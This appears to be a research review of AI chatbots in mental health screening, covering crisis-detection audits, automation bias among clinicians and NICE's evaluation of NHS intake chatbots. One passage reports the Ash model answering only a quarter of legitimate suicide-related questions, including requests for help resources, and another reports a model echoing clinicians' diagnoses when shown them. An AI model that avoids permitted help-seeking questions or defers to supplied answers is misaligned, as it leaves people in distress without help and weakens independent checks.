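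All three failures involved self-harm without clear suicidal intent. One user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. Another agreed to contact someone but received no hotline number. In the third conversation, Ash talked the user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning crisis services, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away. Stamatis and colleagues rightly count all three as failures, although a clinician might think the last conversation went well.

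The judge's instructions also affect what the audit can find. They tell the judge to treat a user's explicit denial of any intention to act as a strong protective factor, and usually not to flag such a user if they are also engaged and seeking help, even if they have passive thoughts of death. NHS England, however, tells practitioners not to take denials at face value. A clinician would have seen a conversation cleared for this reason only if it was in a separate random sample.

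### Three false-negative figures

Stamatis and colleagues report three main figures for missed cases, each with a different denominator.

The first failure rate is 0.38%, or 3 failures among the 800 conversations the judge flagged. It looks small partly because the 800 include 456 conversations the classifier had already caught and 264 in which clinicians found no risk. The paper defines the failure rate as the share of *clinician-confirmed* cases in which the user got no crisis resources. Clinicians confirmed 80 cases, so by that definition the rate is 3 in 80, or 3.8%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 11%. The classifier had missed all 80 cases, so the rate for all risk conversations was probably lower.

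The second figure, 0.94%, is an upper limit on the failure rate among the 318 conversations that the judge flagged only once or twice in September. None of them was a known failure. The figure helps assess whether raising the review threshold in December would have hidden many cases, but it doesn't measure how many cases the judge missed altogether.

For the third figure, clinicians reviewed 600 of the 20,000 conversations, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's or the classifier's results. They found six that involved risk, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The upper limit of 0.50% comes from the rule of three, a quick estimate of how common an event could be when a sample contains none.

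Let *p* be the true share of conversations in which Ash misses a risk. The chance that one random conversation contains no miss is 1 − *p*, so the chance of seeing no misses in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*. For 600 conversations, *p* is about 0.5%. If Ash missed a risk in more than 0.5% of conversations, a random sample of 600 would contain at least one miss more than 95% of the time.

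The limit is a share of *all* conversations, most of which did not involve suicide or self-harm. If 1% involve risk, as in the sample, 20,000 conversations would include about 200 with risk. A limit of 0.5% would still allow Ash to miss 100 conversations, or half of those with risk.

For the six risk conversations alone, none of which Ash missed, the same equation (without the approximation, which is poor for small samples) gives an upper limit of 39% for the miss rate. The true rate may be far lower, but six cases are too few to rule out 39%. To show that Ash misses fewer than 5% of risk conversations, clinicians would need about 60 of them with no misses. At a base rate of 1%, they would have to read around 6,000 random conversations to find that many.

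Stamatis and colleagues also estimate a total of between 3 and 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations, after allowing for cases the judge might have missed. This assumes that the judge detects Ash's failures as reliably as it detected the six cases in the random sample. Failures may well be harder to detect, because Ash and the judge could both misread the same vague or coded language.

The judge's results show that recognition is much easier than prediction. In the random sample, the judge flagged all six risk conversations and five of the other 594, so about 55% of its flags were correct, compared with fewer than 3% in the prediction example.

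### What real conversations add

One Ash user invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier missed it, but the conversational model used the symbols' earlier meanings and gave crisis resources. A researcher writing simulated patients would probably not think of such a code.

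The audit covered only users who had agreed to share their data and only sessions with at least three messages, so it excluded anyone who wrote one desperate message and left after the reply. It also counted a conversation as a success if the user received crisis resources. A chatbot that gave a phone number and then changed the subject would pass, even though moving on after a worrying remark was one of GPT-4o's main faults in the Johns Hopkins interviews.

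A model that avoids the subject of suicide can also appear safe. Stamatis and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to Ash's conversational model and six general-purpose models, including a request for the best online resources for someone who had been having suicidal thoughts. Ash answered directly 25% of the time, compared with 74% to 100% for the others. They acknowledge that this low rate could reflect sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance.

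### Suicide, partner violence and substance misuse

Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, tested whether GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet could distinguish suicidality or self-harm from partner violence and substance misuse. They surveyed 180 people about a past experience of one of these dangers and turned each person's answers into a short case description. Both models named the right kind of danger every time, but the test was easy because each description featured one main danger and stated it openly.

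The models had more trouble judging severity, especially for suicidality. GPT-4 agreed with the person's own rating in 80% of suicidality cases, 83% of substance cases and 88% of partner violence cases. Claude's figures were 78%, 79% and 86%. With only about 50 people in each of the suicidality and violence groups, these gaps could be due to chance. People's own ratings are also an uncertain standard, since someone in danger may not have realised how serious the danger was.

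In the second part of the study, 111 of the participants read the model's response to their own case. About 86% agreed with the actions it suggested, and 71% felt understood (64% in the suicidality group). Participants rated the accuracy of the case descriptions at 3.2 out of 5 on average, so the models may have assessed something rather different from what happened.

The third part tested a chatbot, Amanda, while a second model monitored the conversation for signs of danger. When the second model detected any, a third took over and asked a fixed set of questions. Research assistants played the users in 40 planned cases. In this test, the system did best on suicide and self-harm, where it asked all the required questions, compared with 95% for partner violence and 87% for substances.

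The system skipped questions when it treated the answer as already given. For example, if someone mentioned no longer using a substance, it sometimes failed to ask when they had stopped. In one case, a person said they felt unsafe with their partner, and the system moved on to offering support before finishing the assessment. An ordinary program could prevent this by checking that every required question had an answer. Vowels and colleagues warn that an incomplete assessment could falsely reassure someone and delay them from seeking help.

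### What happens after a flag

When the Amanda system finds a clear risk, it displays contact details and ends the conversation. Ash shows its banner and can continue talking. Continuing seems safer, at least until a human takes over, because the service can still reach the person. But both systems leave the person to make the call. NHS England criticises the question "Can you keep yourself safe?" for putting too much responsibility on someone in distress, and giving them only a phone number does the same.

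A clinical service that uses an AI interviewer should name a member of staff responsible for each flag. That person needs the transcript, the patient's phone number and current location, and the authority to act. NHS England says that immediate action may include contacting emergency services or someone the patient trusts, and that the duty to share information overrides confidentiality when there is an immediate risk to life. It also tells practitioners to explain the limits of confidentiality early, so an AI interviewer should tell patients before the first question who will read their answers, how soon, and when the service might contact someone else.

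How fast staff should respond depends on what the patient has said. NICE gives priority to referrals when distress or suicidal intent is increasing, but sets no deadline for responding to a flag from software. Its guideline, as summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *Self-harm*, requires a GP who has assessed someone after self-harm to provide initial aftercare within 48 hours. That is too long to wait after a flag, because nobody has assessed the person yet. If a patient describes a current plan, a human should join or call while the conversation is still open. A clinician might reasonably decide that someone who described suicidal thoughts from years ago can wait until the next day.

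Many flags will come when the clinic is closed. Suppose a service holds 10,000 conversations a month, 1% involve risk, and its software is as accurate as Slingshot's judge was in the random sample. Staff would receive about 180 flags, 100 of them genuine. If people used the service evenly around the clock and staff worked 40 hours a week, about 140 of the flags would arrive outside working hours. A flag sent to an inbox at 11 pm on Friday would go unread until 9 am on Monday, 58 hours later.

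The system from Vowels and colleagues can email an alert to a researcher, but they left this feature off because the cases were fictional. Before a service admits patients, it should test the whole process by having staff play patients, including at three in the morning, and measuring how long it takes a human to contact them. It should also test what happens when the first person on call doesn't answer or the patient has closed the app. Designing alerts so that staff notice the important ones is a separate problem.

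A service that can't provide overnight staff can reasonably either arrange for a crisis line to take direct transfers, so that patients don't have to make a new call, or offer the AI interview only when someone is on duty. Limiting the hours gives up some of the round-the-clock access that makes these systems attractive, but patients can still call a crisis line at night, and they won't wrongly assume that someone at the clinic has read what they wrote.

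## Clinicians reviewing AI assessments

A clinician's review of the software's flags and scores is supposed to protect patients from the software's mistakes. The review improves on the software alone only if the clinician corrects more wrong results than they introduce by overturning right ones. For the software to improve on a clinician working alone, it must correct more of the clinician's mistakes than it causes.

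A clinician and a program can do worse together than either would alone. Suppose both assess the same 100 patients, and the clinician then sees the program's answer and makes the final decision (the numbers are invented):

| First answers | Patients | Right after review |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 70 |
| Only the software right | 15 | 5 |
| Only the clinician right | 10 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 0 |
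| Total | 100 | 78 |

Alone, the software correctly assesses 85 of 100 patients and the clinician 80. When they disagree, the clinician rejects the software's answer in 10 of the 15 cases where it is right and accepts it in 7 of the 10 where it is wrong. The final decision is right for only 78 patients. A clinician who always chose correctly between the two answers would be right about 95. The software and the clinician give the same wrong answer for the other five.

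Researchers can count both kinds of change by recording the clinician's answer before and after the advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images, and the results were much better than in the example. Across 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 wrong answers and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the software had given the same correct answer as the clinician's first, so its recommendation can't easily explain the change. Results this good are not typical. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which teams of clinicians and software outperformed both the clinician alone and the software alone less often than expected.

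### Different mistakes in the same interview

A second opinion is most useful when the two assessors make different mistakes. The best psychiatric evidence on this is *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, a study led from Mannheim, Germany. A person trained to play patients portrayed depression, mania and schizophrenia in three separate unscripted interviews of 24 to 33 minutes. The 108 clinicians, most early in their careers, each watched at least one interview on video and marked 100 symptoms as absent, present or not assessable. Ten language models rated the same symptoms from transcripts. Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the reference answers.

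GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most accurate models, at 72%, compared with an average of 68% for the clinicians. GPT-5.1 scored at the 64th percentile of the clinicians. It led their average by 8 percentage points on the mania interview and by 2 on each of the other two, but all three differences could be due to chance. The comparison also somewhat favours GPT-5.1, because the researchers picked the best of ten models using the same three interviews. The clinicians' most common answer to each item was right 77% of the time, more often than the model's.

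The table compares the errors in those most common answers with GPT-5.1's errors, out of 300 ratings each.

| Type of error | Clinicians | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer where the experts found too little evidence | 44 | 33 |
| Answered "not assessable" where the experts could tell | 5 | 37 |
| Marked an absent symptom as present | 14 | 9 |
| Marked a present symptom as absent | 6 | 5 |
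| Total | 69 | 84 |

The clinicians tended to infer too much. Of their 44 answers without enough evidence, 16 marked a symptom as present and 28 marked it as absent. Unsupported "absent" answers may be more dangerous in screening, because the symptom is recorded as ruled out when the interview left it unresolved. GPT-5.1 often made the same mistake, but it was much more likely than the clinicians to leave a question open unnecessarily.

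This was partly because the model could not see the patient. It answered "not assessable" 63% of the time on nine items that depend on observation, such as motor restlessness. But it also gave that answer on 19% of the other items, compared with 11% for the clinicians.

The researchers then simulated using the model to settle disagreements. They formed 2,091 pairs of clinicians who had rated the same video. The pairs disagreed on 35.5% of ratings, and the researchers settled each disagreement with GPT-5.1's rating, a board-certified clinician's rating, or one of the pair's own ratings, chosen at random.

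| Disputed ratings settled correctly | Depression | Mania | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42% | 46% | 41% |
| Board-certified clinician | 63% | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.1 | 69% | 71% | 52% |

Random choice is a weak comparison. At most one of two conflicting answers can be right, so choosing between them at random cannot average more than 50% accuracy, and real colleagues would discuss the patient. The board-certified group was also small, with three clinicians for the schizophrenia video.

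No clinician in the simulation saw the model's ratings. A computer inserted them automatically, so clinicians could not reject a correct rating or accept a wrong one. The simulation also left a rating unchanged whenever both clinicians had made the same mistake. The Central Institute of Mental Health in Mannheim acknowledges in its announcement, *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI’s Potential in Psychopathological Assessment*, that the results do not show whether AI improves assessment in everyday practice.

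### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Research on how clinicians respond to wrong advice predates the wide use of language models. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. The researchers wrote the recommendations, presented them as the output of machine-learning models, and made one in three wrong. Five experts had scored each possible drug from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

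The clinicians averaged 0.36 without advice, 0.38 with good advice and 0.30 with wrong advice. Overall, the advice made no difference, although someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.67. Wrong advice did harm, but the clinicians lost far more by ignoring good advice. Explanations did not protect them from wrong advice. The lowest score, 0.26, came when a wrong recommendation appeared with a list of details from the patient's history that supposedly supported it.

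Early results with language models were similar. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, access to a model did not significantly improve diagnosis. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

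A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how wrong AI advice affects physicians' diagnoses. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

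Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points, twice the overall difference. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the others. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

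This is strong evidence that training and voluntary use are not enough to protect physicians from wrong advice. But every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT's recommendations, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of good advice in three cases. A third group working without AI would have separated these effects. The group given flawed recommendations also saw errors in half its cases, which may be far more than a real product would make.

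In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, with or without live suggestions from a commercial assistant. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 39% of the time if they could not. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. But doctors often made the same mistake as the software independently, which is a problem for any plan that relies on review, because reviewers are unlikely to question a result they would have reached anyway.

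Overall, the doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three choices 75% of the time with the assistant and 62% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, the unassisted doctors could not use their usual reference sources, and the study had authors from the company that makes the assistant.

Experience partly protects reviewers against accepting errors. In a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have led the radiologists to trust the later ones. A psychiatric service that assigns review to its most junior staff because the task looks routine may therefore be choosing the people most likely to accept an error.

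None of these trials tested clinicians reviewing psychiatric interviews conducted by a language model. Their percentages can't predict how many of the model's missed cases a psychiatrist would catch, but they are a good reason to measure that number instead of assuming that review works.

### Pop-up alerts at Vanderbilt

Before clinicians can judge a warning, they have to notice it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of alert in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. These clinics did not screen everyone for suicide risk. A statistical model used each patient's diagnoses, medication, past visits and demographic details to estimate their risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the record system randomly assigned the visit to either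 a pop-up window that interrupted the clinician or a notice in the patient's summary panel that the clinician could open or ignore.

Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%) and 12 of 307 with the passive notice (4%). In the previous year, the same clinics had documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits, so the passive notice seems not to have increased assessments.

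Clinicians responded to the pop-up by choosing to assess the patient in 121 visits, but only 63 of those visits had an assessment in the notes. In the others, the clinician may have had a conversation with the patient without recording it, or not had one at all. Counting only documented assessments, the assessment rate was 22% with the pop-up and 4% with the passive notice.

The trial was too small to show whether the alerts prevented suicide attempts, and the researchers found no recorded attempts or suicidal thoughts in either group during the next 30 days. The model's estimates were probably much too high for these patients. They averaged about 3.4%, which would imply about 19 attempts among the 561 patients, though other hospitals may have treated some attempts that are missing from Vanderbilt's records.

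Clinicians who see too many alerts start dismissing them, so an AI interviewer should interrupt someone only for urgent results, such as a suicide plan it has just recorded. If pop-ups also appeared for every raised depression score, staff would learn to close them before reading them. For results that can wait, a notice in the record is enough, provided that somebody is assigned to check these notices.

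### Who should assess first

If seeing the software's answer influences clinicians' judgement, they could assess the patient first. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this approach with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. The researchers randomly assigned participants to give their first answer before or after seeing the software's suggestion. Everyone answered twice so that both groups put in similar effort. When the suggestion was wrong, both the public and the physicians did worse if they had seen it first.

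The physicians otherwise resisted wrong advice fairly well, even when a language model wrote a persuasive explanation for it. But without help, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, adds that physicians deferred especially strongly when the model's explanation came first.

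A trial of 70 American physicians seems to show the opposite. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, a customised version of GPT-4 gave its answer either before or after the physician did. Average scores were 75% without AI, 82% when the physician went first and 85% when the model did. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the model's answer first scored about 9 points higher.

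The results are compatible because the model alone scored 87% in this trial, so deferring to it usually helped, and an average over all cases would hide the harm done by its occasional errors. Xu and colleagues looked separately at the cases where the software was wrong, and a service worried about rare but serious misses should do the same. Even in the group that answered first, physicians' decisions about diagnosis and next steps got worse in 8% of cases after they saw the model's opinion.

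The model can also defer to the clinician. In a sample of cases that Everett and colleagues examined, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% of the time when it had not. The researchers had told the model to make its own assessment. For a second opinion to be independent, the model has to finish before it receives the clinician's notes, and the clinician has to finish before seeing the model's result.

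Having clinicians assess patients before seeing the AI's assessment suits a clinic where a psychiatrist interviews every patient anyway. It makes little sense for a screener meant to spare clinicians from seeing most people, because they would have to assess everyone.

A service could instead have the software show evidence before its conclusion. The clinician would first see transcript passages grouped by symptom, without a score or suggested diagnosis. After the clinician recorded a rating, the software would show its own and highlight any difference. If the system stored both ratings and the final decision, the service could count how many errors the clinician had corrected and how many the software had caused.

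The evidence for this design is indirect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was sometimes wrong. Those who saw the model's explanations recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers, while those who saw only its answers recovered from 27.5%. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and did not improve accuracy.

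One reason for the difference may be that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument, while a few quotations from an interview do not. The software may not have based its score on those quotations either. If it misses a remark about suicide, it will probably also leave that remark out of the passages it selects. The clinician therefore needs the whole transcript, and the software should also show evidence against each symptom and list the topics the interview did not cover.

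### Checking the people the software cleared

In the Vanderbilt trial, 7,136 of the 7,732 visits did not trigger an alert. The researchers did not check whether those patients were at risk, so the trial cannot show how many the model missed. Many services would not know this about their own software either, because they would review only the people it flags.

The patients a screener flags cannot include any false negatives. Suppose two clinics use a screener, and each reviews its 220 flagged patients and finds that 85 are ill. Each clinic has also cleared 780 people, of whom 15 are ill in the first clinic and 115 in the second. The screener's sensitivity is 85% in the first clinic and 43% in the second, but the two sets of reviews look identical, and reviewing the flagged patients more carefully would not reveal the difference.

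The service has to assess some of the people it cleared. Suppose it screens 10,000 people a year, flags 2,200 and confirms that 850 of them are ill. It then chooses 300 of the 7,800 cleared people at random and gives them a full diagnostic interview. If 6 of the 300 are ill, the estimated number of missed cases is

6 ÷ 300 × 7,800 = 156,

and the estimated sensitivity is 850 ÷ (850 + 156), or 84%. With only 6 cases found, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 94%. That is imprecise, but it would reveal a disaster like the one in the second clinic.

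The service can find more missed cases by interviewing extra people whose scores fell just below the threshold, as long as it corrects for this when estimating the total. If 1,000 of the cleared people had such scores, it might interview 150 of them and 150 of the other 6,800. Finding 9 ill people in the first group and 1 in the second would imply 60 missed cases among the near misses and about 45 among the rest. Without the correction, the estimate would be 260 instead of about 105. The service still has to interview some people with very low scores, because any who are ill are the cases the software got most wrong.

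The interviewer should not know the software's result. McLeod, Cohen and colleagues (*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment*, 2026) studied what happened when Headway, an American network of mental health providers, began showing AI ratings to its auditors. The ten auditors, all licensed therapists, checked intake notes against 13 criteria, including whether the provider had asked about suicidal thoughts and planned for safety. The average pass rate then rose by about 2%, but changes for individual auditors ranged from a 35% fall to a 35% rise. The largest shifts were on items where auditors agreed with the AI at least 90% of the time.

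The AI may have helped the reviewers notice things they had missed, or they may simply have deferred to it. The study cannot show which, because nobody had independently established the right answers. It also compared two periods without randomisation, so other changes may have played a part. Whatever the explanation, an audit is not an independent check on the software if the auditor is shown the software's answer.

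Some people will decline the audit interview, and if they are more often ill than those who accept, the audit will underestimate the number of missed cases. The service should report how many declined.

### How much staff time review takes

Review takes long enough that a service has to plan staff time for it. Headway's auditors needed about 8 minutes per intake note. The Mannheim clinicians had roughly 45 minutes (the length of the video plus 15 minutes) to rate 100 symptoms. The table applies these times to the service that screens 10,000 people a year.

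| Task | Time per person | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Brief check of the notes of 2,200 flagged people | 8 minutes | 293 |
| Full rating of the interviews of 2,200 flagged people | 45 minutes | 1,650 |
| Full rating of all 10,000 interviews | 45 minutes | 7,500 |
| SCID with 300 cleared people | 30–120 minutes | 150–600 |

If each clinician reviews for 1,500 hours a year, fully rating every interview would take five clinicians. Rating only the flagged people and auditing 300 of the others would take between 1.2 and 1.5 clinicians. These figures exclude appointments for the people who turn out to be ill, time spent contacting patients, and cover for holidays and nights.

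AI assistance may not save much time. Headway's auditors saved 0.7 minutes per note, or 8%, after they began seeing the AI's ratings. The Spanish doctors' consultations became 10.7% longer. If a business case allows two minutes to review a half-hour interview, the reviewer can check the software's summary but not the interview itself.

A service can test whether its reviewers have enough time by mixing cases with known errors into their normal work. The test also needs cases where the software was right, because reviewers who reject everything would catch every error. Let *e* be the share of the software's results that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *o* the share of right results that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

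*c* × *e* > *o* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose the software is wrong about 100 of 1,000 people, and reviewers correct 75% of its errors but overturn 10% of its right results. They fix 75 errors and introduce 90, leaving 115 instead of 100. The review could still be worthwhile if most of the corrected errors were missed cases and most of the new ones were false alarms, so the service should count the two separately and weigh them by the harm each does. It should also run the test at the end of a shift and at the busiest time of the week, when reviewers have the least time to read.

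## Intake chatbots in England's NHS Talking Therapies

NHS Talking Therapies already uses chatbots on a large scale, but its rules require a clinician to assess every patient before treatment. The programme received 1.83 million referrals in 2023/24, according to NICE's *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025).

### From referral to assessment

People can refer themselves or be referred by a GP, a hospital or a community service. Staff check the referral information for risks such as suicide, and a health professional contacts anyone who seems to be at risk. Staff also check whether the person is old enough, has a GP in the area and has a problem the programme can treat. Some services give the routine checks to an administrator, who passes on anything worrying, while others leave all the checks to the first appointment. That appointment, the initial clinical assessment, is usually by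 phone and lasts 45 to 60 minutes. The clinician then chooses a "problem descriptor", a diagnostic code for the main problem that treatment will address.

Limbic Access is a chatbot that people can use at any hour on the websites of some NHS Talking Therapies services. It first asks for the person's age and GP, and directs them elsewhere if they don't meet the service's criteria. It then collects their contact and demographic details and gives them the PHQ-9 for depression, the GAD-7 for anxiety, and a scale measuring how much their problems interfere with daily life. It also asks further screening questions about what brought them to the service. The eligibility checks and standard questionnaires follow fixed rules.

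A machine-learning model then uses her answers to estimate which disorders are most likely. If panic disorder ranks highest, the chatbot can add a questionnaire about panic. Because the model chooses questionnaires rather than composing questions, Limbic Access is closer to HopeBot than to PsyCIDRA's free-form interviews. Limbic told NICE that a referral takes most people about 9 minutes, or 11 if they have a physical disability.

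If the software detects a risk, it alerts clinical staff, although nobody may be at work at that hour on a Sunday. It also sends the service a report with her main concerns, a risk level, her scores and the predicted disorders. A clinician can read this before phoning her, and should repeat the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 if more than two weeks have passed. The clinician decides on the problem descriptor and discusses treatment with her.

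Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant first asks for referral details, and asks the clinical questions, including the PHQ-9, only after the service has accepted the referral. The chatbot may therefore not ask someone about suicidal thoughts until that decision has been made. Wysa also searches what people type for signs of self-harm or domestic violence, using language-processing software and a list of risk phrases. The list can catch only the wordings it contains, and would have missed the Ash user who wrote about suicide in coloured shapes. NICE's comparison of Wysa and Limbic does not give the equivalent detail for Limbic.

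### Permission to collect information

NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025), published on 24 July, allows services to use both chatbots for three years with people aged 16 and over. It is an early value assessment, a provisional decision about a promising product with limited evidence. The companies must arrange funding for further research and confirm each year that the research is going to plan. NICE can withdraw the guidance if they do not, and after three years it will decide whether the NHS should adopt the products routinely. About 40% of Talking Therapies services were using Limbic Access when NICE made the decision. An undated page from Limbic gives figures of 45% of services and more than 500,000 patients.

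The permission covers only collecting information. The programme's manual reserves problem descriptors for a full assessment led by a clinician, so NICE left diagnosis out of its evaluation. But Limbic Access predicts diagnoses and includes them in its reports to clinicians. A service that uses those predictions relies on a function that NICE has not evaluated. NICE also heard that some areas were using digital tools to send people into digital therapy without an assessment, which the manual does not allow.

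NHS England objected strongly to the draft guidance, questioning in NICE's *Draft Guidance Themed Comments* whether the NHS would recognise guidance that did not address diagnostic accuracy. Talking Therapies services often mistake obsessive-compulsive disorder, panic disorder, social anxiety and PTSD for depression or generalised anxiety. NHS England hoped that chatbots would help clinicians recognise these conditions, but feared that misleading chatbot reports could make the mistakes more common. It also warned that average treatment results could improve while patients with some conditions were misdiagnosed more often and did worse.

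Limbic, by contrast, objected that describing both products as tools for gathering information hid the difference between them and lowered the standard of evidence. Limbic had a commercial interest in that distinction, but it was right that information a chatbot selects can influence a clinician's decision. NICE kept diagnosis out of the evaluation but added diagnostic accuracy to its research plan for services that use the software's predictions.

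### The 93% accuracy claim

Limbic Access is 93% accurate at classifying the eight common disorders that Talking Therapies treats, according to Limbic's announcement, *AI mental health chatbot that predicts disorders becomes first in world* (Carrington, 2023). The announcement does not explain how Limbic calculated the figure. The figure could mean that the software named the right disorder for 93% of patients, or that it was right on 93% of separate yes-or-no judgements, one for each disorder.

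Suppose every patient has exactly one of the eight disorders and the software names one. If it names the wrong disorder, it has still correctly ruled out six others, so it scores 75% for that patient. It could therefore score 93% overall by naming the right disorder for only 72% of patients. A program that never named a disorder would score 87.5%, because it would be right on seven of every eight judgements.

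The quality of the reference standard is also unclear. The data came from 21,725 people, 890 of whom used the model after its release, and Limbic calls the result a "diagnostic-match" in its comments to NICE. This suggests that the company compared predictions with the diagnoses in the services' records. If so, a model that copied clinicians' habit of recording panic disorder as generalised anxiety would be marked correct when it repeated the mistake. Clinicians who had seen a prediction might also be more likely to agree with it.

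Limbic has some evidence on these concerns. In a company test with 40 clinicians, half of the 40 cases came with a wrong suggestion from the software, and Limbic concluded that the suggestions did not bias clinicians' decisions. Early results from a randomised trial also suggest that clinicians diagnose more specific anxiety disorders with the newer version of Limbic Access, which chooses questionnaires for those disorders, than with the older version. The extra diagnoses would be valuable if correct, but checking them requires an independent diagnostic interview. The 93% figure covers only the classification of disorders and does not measure how many suicidal patients the software flags.

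### Access to care and time saved

The evidence on access is better. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, a 2024 study in Nature Medicine, covered about 129,400 people in 28 services, half of which introduced Limbic Access. The table gives the change in referrals from before to after its introduction, as reported by NICE.

| | Services with Limbic | Services without Limbic |
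|---|---|---|
| All referrals | +15% | +6% |
| Asian and Asian British people | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British people | +40% | +4% |
| Non-binary people | +179% | −5% |

The researchers did not assign the chatbot at random, and a service that introduces one may also improve its website or advertise more. They checked the result by comparing services with similar waiting times, recovery rates and patients. The differences for Asian and Black people are large enough that the chatbot probably explains at least part of them. The figure for non-binary people is harder to interpret, because a few extra referrals can produce a large percentage increase in a small group.

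Users' comments offer a possible explanation. Of 42,332 people who left feedback, about 42% said the process was easy, fast or convenient, and about 9% liked not having to talk to a human. But more referrals do not necessarily mean that more people get effective treatment, and NHS England pointed out that unsuitable referrals would add to services' work.

Chatbots may also put some people off. When Wysa was the only way to self-refer online, people completed 91% of the referrals they began, leaving 11,325 unfinished. When services also offered an ordinary form, completion was 69% to 73%, perhaps because some people switched to the form. NICE's *Committee discussion* concludes that chatbots are unlikely to disadvantage anyone if services keep other routes open. Those routes help only patients who know about them, and in NICE's own survey only 9% of respondents who answered a question about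 alternatives to digital technology said their service had offered one, while 42% were unsure. Most respondents, though, had not used Limbic or Wysa.

*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments*, a 2023 study of 64,862 patients, found that assessments lasted an average of 41.6 minutes after a Limbic referral and 54.4 minutes after other referrals. Limbic's patients had slightly milder problems, but their assessments were still shorter after the researchers adjusted for severity. Clinicians also need time to read Limbic's report, which took just under two minutes in the company's data. One expert told NICE that reviewing a referral took five minutes with Limbic and three without.

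On paper, the time saved easily covers Limbic's cost. Limbic charges up to £6.59 per referral, and an hour-long assessment costs £186, so saving just over two minutes would cover the fee. But NHS England said clinicians usually set aside 1.5 to 2 hours for an assessment and its administration. A clinician would have to complete at least eight assessments in a day before the time saved made room for another. The final guidance instead expects clinicians to use the time for better conversations, which could benefit patients but would not directly shorten the waiting list.

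These two Limbic studies are the only peer-reviewed sources among the 13 that NICE's reviewers used. Both tested the older version of Limbic Access, and most of their authors had links to Limbic. Most of the 13 sources had no comparison group, and Wysa supplied no published studies.

### The research NICE has asked for

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for digital front door technologies* identifies three essential gaps in the evidence. The companies need to show whether the chatbots collect good information and improve the assessment, whether they change treatment decisions and patients' outcomes, and whether they save staff time and money. Evidence on patients' experience would strengthen their case but is not essential.

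For services that use predicted diagnoses, NICE wants a study that compares clinicians working alone with clinicians who see the predictions, and checks both groups' diagnoses against a standard diagnostic interview. This would address NHS England's main concern and also measure sensitivity and specificity, which the 93% figure does not.

Four studies were under way or unpublished when NICE made its decision.

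| Study | Comparison | Participants | Expected end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limbic randomised trial | Newer and older versions | 5,030 | December 2024 |
| Limbic multi-site study | Limbic and other referrals | 104,874 | December 2025 |
| Limbic study in Surrey | Newer and older versions | 3,715 in early data | Not published |
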